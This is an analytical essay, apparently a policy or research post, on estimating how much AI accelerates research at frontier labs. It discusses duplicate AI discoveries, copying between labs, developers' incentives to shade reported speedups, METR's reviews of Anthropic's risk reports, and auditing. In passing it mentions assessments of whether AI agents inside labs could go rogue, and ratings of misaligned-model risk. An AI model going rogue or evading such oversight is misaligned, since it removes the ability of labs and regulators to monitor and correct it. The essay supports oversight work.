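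On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and OpenAI's result was independent and concurrent. A table in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) shows that the two papers give the same formula for the algorithm's running time.

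This case fits the two-lab example closely. If Anthropic had not used AI, the field would still have learned of the refutation from OpenAI on the same day. If OpenAI had not used AI, Anthropic already had the algorithm and could have published it soon afterwards. If neither had used AI, the hypothesis might have stood for many more years, since people had failed to refute it for 27 years and hundreds of papers assumed it was true.

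Anthropic's model generated 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) to find the algorithm. That is a small amount for a major developer, so any lab with an equally good model could probably have found it too.

A second duplicate result followed within a month. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof on November 23 that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released one later that day. This central conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic proved a somewhat stronger result, but Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar.

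Same-day releases can make discoveries look more simultaneous than they were. A lab that has been polishing a proof for weeks has a good reason to publish it within hours of a rival's announcement. A lab could also start work only after hearing of the rival's success. Anthropic's record for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more useful than the release dates because it dates the discovery to ten days before OpenAI's announcement, which rules out copying from that announcement.

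Other results were not matched by a second lab. Aaronson credits a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to Anthropic alone. He also describes a fast new algorithm for a classic network problem, with main ideas from OpenAI's Astra model. But these results were at most a few weeks old when he wrote. By Merton's reasoning, nobody has much reason to look for them now that they have been found, so we may never learn whether another lab's model would have found them in the spring.

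Two AI discoveries can also have a single cause. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, Hall reports that an MIT student and a pair of University of California cryptographers each used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to prove the same result. Both efforts depended on that model, so both might have failed without it. Discoveries made with different models, such as Claude and one of OpenAI's, are more independent, but the models have learned from much of the same public literature and may tend to try the same approaches.

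AI systems from different labs probably make the same discoveries less often in AI research than in mathematics. Famous open problems in mathematics are public, and a model can work on them without large experiments, whereas much of a lab's research concerns its own code and chips. For example, AlphaEvolve discovered a rule for a kernel that Google used to train Gemini. No rival would have found that rule, because no rival was training Gemini. Several labs are much more likely to arrive at the same general ideas, such as a better way to use reinforcement learning.

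### How ideas travel between labs

Labs also get each other's advances without rediscovering them, most easily through publication. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two researchers had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Published methods also contributed far more to the NanoGPT records than the contestants' own inventions did.

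Labs now keep much of their best work private, but researchers who change jobs still know which approaches failed, even though they can't legally take files with them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led work on refining its models after pretraining, joined Anthropic in August 2024. California, where most leading American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

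Other labs can also learn from released models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models based on ones from Alibaba and Meta. One of these scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model. Copying a strong model's reasoning was more effective than having the smaller model develop its own. A rival with access to a released model can do something similar unless the developer detects and blocks it.

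Labs share suppliers too. Nvidia supplies most of the industry with chips and the software to run them, so an improvement it makes for one lab usually reaches the others. Anthropic trains some of its models on Google's chips and can therefore benefit when AlphaEvolve improves the chips' design. A lab that built no AI tools of its own could buy coding agents from its competitors.

Even a rumor can speed up research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began working on the remaining Millennium Prize problems (famous math problems with a million-dollar prize each) on September 1, 2026, after its researchers heard that two had been solved. A week later, it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It had used roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. The rumor persuaded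 OpenAI to spend that money, whether or not it included any mathematical details. If the rumored solutions came from another lab's AI, taking AI away from that lab would also have delayed OpenAI's proof.

It is harder to establish where the ideas in that proof came from. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved a related problem that many saw as a step toward Navier–Stokes. They had worked together privately, with help from both companies' models. According to Scientific American, the general approach behind OpenAI's proof came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

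Copying also changes the estimate of how much AI helps a single lab. Suppose that in the two-lab example, either lab can copy the method three months after the other finds it. If only A had no AI, it could copy B's method in month 16 (13 + 3) instead of taking 24 months to find it. AI therefore saves A only 4 months instead of 12. If neither lab had AI, A would still need 24 months.

Because labs learn from each other, no lab can serve as an untreated control for another. If B had no AI, it would still copy A's method in month 15. An analyst who compared A with B would conclude that AI had saved three months, but without AI the field would have waited a year longer for the method. This is the same problem as spillover between teams, on a larger scale. Comparing Anthropic with the other developers behind METR's 1.4x figure, which Lorica reports, can't show how fast Anthropic would have progressed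 without AI, because those developers use AI themselves and learn from Anthropic.

Secrecy makes it harder for labs to copy each other's advances. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, for example, presumably slowed copying. This makes each lab's own AI more important to it, but labs also use more of their AI assistance to rediscover what others already know. AI could then speed up every lab's research considerably while adding much less to the field's total knowledge.

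### Choosing a comparison for a decision

Anthropic's safety threshold compares the company's pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to its research. The result depends on whether other labs still have AI in that comparison. In the example with copying, A has the method in month 12. If only A lacked AI, it would have the method in month 16, so A's AI makes it 1.33 times as fast (16 ÷ 12). If no lab had AI, A would have the method in month 24, so AI at all the labs makes A twice as fast (24 ÷ 12).

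The same lab could therefore pass or fail a test for doubled progress. B's own AI would make B only 1.15 times as fast (15 ÷ 13), because B could copy A if it had no AI. Both labs could truthfully report a speedup far below 2x while AI was doubling the pace of the field.

A threshold meant to detect a feedback loop could then miss one that runs through several companies. For example, one lab's AI might find a better training method, a rival might copy it, and the rival's improved model might find the next one. A company that wants to detect this early should compare its pace of progress with what it would be if no lab had AI. Anthropic's policy partly does this, since it also compares the current pace with the company's fastest pace before AI made significant contributions, when its rivals were probably getting little help from AI too.

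The narrower comparison, in which only the company loses its AI, is better for estimating how much the company would lose by restricting its own tools. To judge how much the rest of the world would gain from that restraint, the company would have to estimate the effect on the whole field. In the example, A could give up AI entirely and delay the method by only a month. This is a good reason for Anthropic to make its commitment to delay development depend on whether a competitor is close behind.

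The comparison a government needs depends on which labs its rules would cover. For a rule that applied to every lab, such as the industry-wide wait Amodei has recommended, it needs to know how the field would progress if all labs lost the same AI assistance. If it can regulate only domestic companies, foreign labs will still have their AI, and the delay could be much shorter. Evidence from one company isn't enough to estimate the delay in either case.

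Governments could learn more by measuring how much the labs' discoveries overlap. Suppose AI at lab A finds 100 useful improvements in a year and AI at lab B finds 80, including 40 that A also found. Together they find 140 different improvements. The field would lose 60 of these that year without A's AI, 40 without B's, and all 140 without either, assuming people would not have found any of them in that time.

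Labs would not want to show each other such lists, but an outside evaluator could compare them in confidence. Following the model of the protein database, each lab would submit a dated description when it confirmed an improvement, and the evaluator would keep it sealed. The evaluator would also need to know where each idea came from, since two labs could share 40 improvements because they think alike or because one hired the other's researchers.

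## Do developers gain by overstating or understating AI's contribution?

An evaluator who compared the labs' discoveries would still depend on each lab to describe AI's part in them accurately. Most of the evidence about AI's contribution has the same problem, since the surveys, code counts and capability scores come largely from the developers. They have good reasons to overstate AI's contribution, but also to understate it.

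### What a developer gains either way

A high figure helps developers attract customers, job candidates and investors. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, and customers will want them more if the company's own researchers work several times as fast with them. Anthropic began the process of selling its shares to the public on October 26, 2026, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the core business plan in that document, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic therefore benefits from showing that the plan is working.

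A large speedup also strengthens the case for stricter rules. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to Brinsa. He may well be sincere, but even sincere advocates of stricter rules have a reason to prefer the highest estimates when the speedup is uncertain.

Developers can benefit from reporting a low figure. If Anthropic judges that it has reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, it plans to adopt much stronger security and more outside review, and it may have to delay development. Regulators also have less reason to investigate a company whose research is speeding up only slightly. And rivals might put more computing power into their own research agents if they knew how well Anthropic's were working. OpenAI, for example, spent millions of dollars on the Millennium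 Prize problems after hearing only a rumor that someone had solved two of them.

Which incentive is stronger depends on how close the company is to its threshold. If the threshold is 2x, a company that believes its speedup is 1.2x can impress customers by claiming 1.4x and still be below the threshold. A company that believes its speedup is 1.97x has a much stronger reason to round down.

### Choosing among true statements

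A developer doesn't have to lie to give either impression. Take again the lab whose pace has doubled but would be only 1.2 times its old pace without AI. By Redwood Research's formulas, the lab's researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to make up for losing their AI. The lab could then truthfully make any of these statements:

| Statement | Impression it gives |
|---|---|
| "Our researchers get as much done as if they worked 3.5 times as fast." | AI's contribution is enormous |
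| "AI caused 80% of our acceleration." | AI's contribution is very large |
| "AI has not doubled our rate of progress." (It has raised it 1.67-fold.) | AI's contribution is moderate |
| "Most of our progress would have happened without AI." (60% would have.) | AI's contribution is modest |

A lab can give a misleading impression of AI's contribution without anyone intending to. The sales team naturally talks about how fast people work, while the team that applies the safety policy talks about overall progress. Anthropic published both kinds of figure in its system card for Mythos Preview.

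### The February report and the missing answer

Anthropic's risk reports are a better test of these incentives than its advertising, because an outside organization has checked some of the reports against the underlying evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

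If METR had had only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR mainly criticized Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model, saying that it asked too few people, offered answer options that were too coarse, and was framed in a way that made the results hard to interpret. METR also cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This favored a reassuring answer, since a model that can't replace any researcher may still make all of them much faster.

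Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Suppose a company asks 16 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 15 say no and one doesn't answer. If the company reports 16 noes, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 17% of similar staff would say yes. If it reports only the 15 noes, that limit is 18%, which is hardly different. The mistake matters more if the missing person would have said yes, because the limit would then be 26%.

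One such mistake is weak evidence of bias, because careless errors happen in both directions. But people tend to check a result more carefully when they don't like it, so errors that favor the company are more likely to be published. An outside reviewer is useful even if everyone at the company is honest, because the reviewer doesn't share the company's sense of which results look right.

METR's comments had some effect. METR wrote a second version of its review to match changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It still recommended that readers use the first version, which assessed the report as METR originally received it.

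### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

In the private version that METR read, the estimate was just below two, with one indicator at 1.97. That version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," which the public did not see, according to Brinsa.

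The two versions are consistent. If Anthropic's best guess was below two, "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair statement of that guess. But it left out how close the guess was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Suppose the estimate was 1.97 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.6, which is slightly narrower than the interval METR later calculated for the growth of Anthropic's capability index. The chance that the true speedup was above two would then be about 46%. That chance would be somewhat lower if, as Anthropic believed, the estimate was probably too high, but reporting only "not yet" would still omit a substantial chance that the speedup was already above two.

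The public wording would have been just as accurate for a speedup of 1.3x as for 1.97x, and those are very different to a forecaster. METR's suggested wording, "roughly two", would have ruled out 1.3x. Mowshowitz doubts that outsiders had much excuse for being surprised, because people inside the labs had been warning loudly that progress was very fast. They had, but nobody could calculate a speedup from such general warnings, whereas the company already had a figure for it.

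Confidentiality is a poor explanation for this wording. Anthropic has a good reason to hide how it speeds up its research, and METR reports that this was the stated reason for the later redactions. But a rival would learn almost nothing useful from reading "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

Uncertainty is a better explanation. METR and Anthropic both found the evidence hard to combine, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote after METR's report that AI was speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". A cautious writer might avoid "roughly two" because readers might take it as a firm measurement. But "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds at least as firm, so uncertainty would have been a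 reason to publish the range.

Anthropic also published other bad news, which counts in its favor. In the same report, it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters that detect misuse). A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models now did too well on its best tests for the results to be informative. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers some of the new information rather alarming and points out that Anthropic did not have to release it. His favorable view of the report assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst information.

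These disclosures make deliberate deception less likely, but they are weaker evidence about how Anthropic rounds its estimate of the speedup. Admitting a gap it has already fixed embarrasses the company, but admitting that the speedup may have exceeded 2x could oblige it to change how it operates.

### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic amended its share filing on November 2, it added a warning about its safety policy that was not in the version from a week earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

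The sequence of public statements looks like a steady rise, but a speedup of 1.97x would have been consistent with all of them.

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic published it | What it said about the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September 22 | System card for Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz reports it | At least 1.5x |
| November 2 | Amended share filing | May imminently meet the definition of dramatic acceleration |

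Anthropic could have given the public a lower figure than it gave investors without trying to mislead either. The August report covered models up to July, and by November the company had newer ones. The threshold also counts a doubling that Anthropic has either observed or expects, so the company could be about to cross it because of a model it has not finished.

The type of document also affects what a company discloses. The new sentence is in the section on risk factors, where companies list what could hurt their business. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to mention anything that might happen. A company has less to fear from leaving something out of a voluntary risk report.

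METR's investigation may have influenced the timing. Its staff finished their work at Anthropic on October 29, and it published its findings on November 5, three days after the amended filing. Anthropic had the right to redact those findings, so it presumably knew roughly what they would be. Selling shares with a prospectus that didn't mention the threshold would have been awkward when an outside evaluator was about to report that progress had approximately doubled. If that is why Anthropic added the sentence, METR's access improved the prospectus even though METR had no role in writing it.

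The warning could also help sell the shares. An investor might worry that crossing the threshold would cause delays, or be pleased that the plan to automate research is ahead of schedule. Mowshowitz thinks the October version of the filing played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. So even within one document, Anthropic had reasons to make AI's effect on research look large and the consequences look manageable.

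The documents are consistent with Anthropic adjusting its figures to suit the audience, but they are also consistent with its speedup rising and its lawyers writing more cautiously than its safety staff. Three or four documents from one company aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. With many reports from many companies, an analyst could check whether far more estimates fall just below two than just above it. If so, companies would almost certainly be adjusting them.

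### Fixing the measure in advance

A developer has less room to pick a convenient figure if it commits to a method before it sees the data. It would have to specify the baseline, the measure of progress, the formula for AI's share and the date of the calculation. It would also have to say how sure it needs to be, which can matter more than any of these choices.

Suppose the threshold is 2x and the estimate has the same relative uncertainty as in the earlier example. If a company must act unless it is 90% confident that the speedup is below 2x, it must act once its estimate reaches about 1.67x. If it must act only when it is 90% confident that the speedup is above 2x, it can wait until its estimate reaches about 2.4x. An estimate of 1.97x would require action under the first rule but not the second. Anthropic's policy requires the company to judge whether it is "plausible" that AI caused a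 doubling, but does not specify how confident the company must be about the doubling itself.

Any measure eventually stops being useful. Benchmarks become too easy, and a team may stop trying to improve its index if it knows the index will determine whether training has to slow down. A developer should therefore be able to change its method, but it should report results from both the old and new methods for a while, so that outsiders can see whether the change lowered the result.

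Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Her argument mainly concerns the risk of losing control of AI, but it also applies to claims about how much AI speeds up research. An auditor can't refute "significantly faster", but could check "between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast as without AI, by this method".

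### Who controls what outsiders can publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how much the terms of outside access can vary within a few months.

| Review | What METR had to work with | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Anthropic's answers and benchmark scores, one interview, ten business days with the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
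| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October 20 | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 5 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

In the first of these, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but it will probably miss a problem that only shows up in data the company didn't provide. Anthropic had the most power over the second review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but readers still can't tell how often a company with a veto uses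 it, because they never see the reviews it blocks.

Anthropic announced the more generous terms in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR access similar to an employee's and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Brinsa reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and decided what evidence METR could publish. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

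Companies seem more open about some subjects than others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents working inside them could go rogue. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence only when the subject was how fast its research was going. A desire to protect trade secrets could explain this, but the incentive to shade the answer is also strongest on this subject.

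Someone other than the developer could decide on redactions. For example, a developer and an evaluator could agree in advance that the evaluator may always publish its estimate, its confidence interval and the share it credits to AI, while a neutral expert decides whether each supporting detail would help a rival. This would prevent a company from using commercial secrecy to hide an embarrassing number, though it would not let outsiders check METR's 80%.

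### Evaluators' own incentives

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason not to offend that company. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it could not have done this investigation without access that Anthropic is free to withdraw. Anthropic could also invite a friendlier evaluator next time.

There is little sign that this softened METR's conclusions. METR criticized the February report, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and publicly suggested more informative wording for the August report. Evaluators also have an incentive to report alarming findings, which bring them attention and funding. But METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before they started, which makes it less likely that they were just confirming what they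 already believed.

Using several evaluators would help with both incentives, provided that the developer can't choose which results to publish. So would having each evaluator work with several developers at once, as METR did in its pilot. An evaluator that loses access to one of four developers can still do most of its work, and everyone can see which developer withdrew.

### Required reports and auditors

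A legal duty to report would go further, because a company could not end the arrangement when the numbers became inconvenient. But if a high figure automatically led to stricter rules, companies would have more reason to report a low one. And if the law required them to report "AI's contribution" without specifying a measure, a lab like the one in the earlier example could choose whether to report 3.5x, 1.67x or 40%.

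Regulators would get more reliable information by requiring developers to report the inputs to their estimates. Headcount, the division of compute, capability scores and the dates when staff got each model are harder to distort than a judgment about how much progress AI caused. Developers could submit these inputs confidentially, and the regulator could apply the same formula to all of them. This still wouldn't establish what would have happened without AI, but developers could no longer choose the method after seeing the result.

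The main commitments are voluntary for now. Anthropic notes that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

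The value of outside auditors depends on what companies ask them to examine. An audit that checked only whether a company followed its own procedures would probably have caught the missing survey response in the February report, since anyone who counted the answers could have found it. The same audit might not have changed the wording of the August report, because Anthropic's public statement matched its internal best guess. To correct the August report, an auditor would have to compare the public and private versions and be free to publish the range that the company left out.
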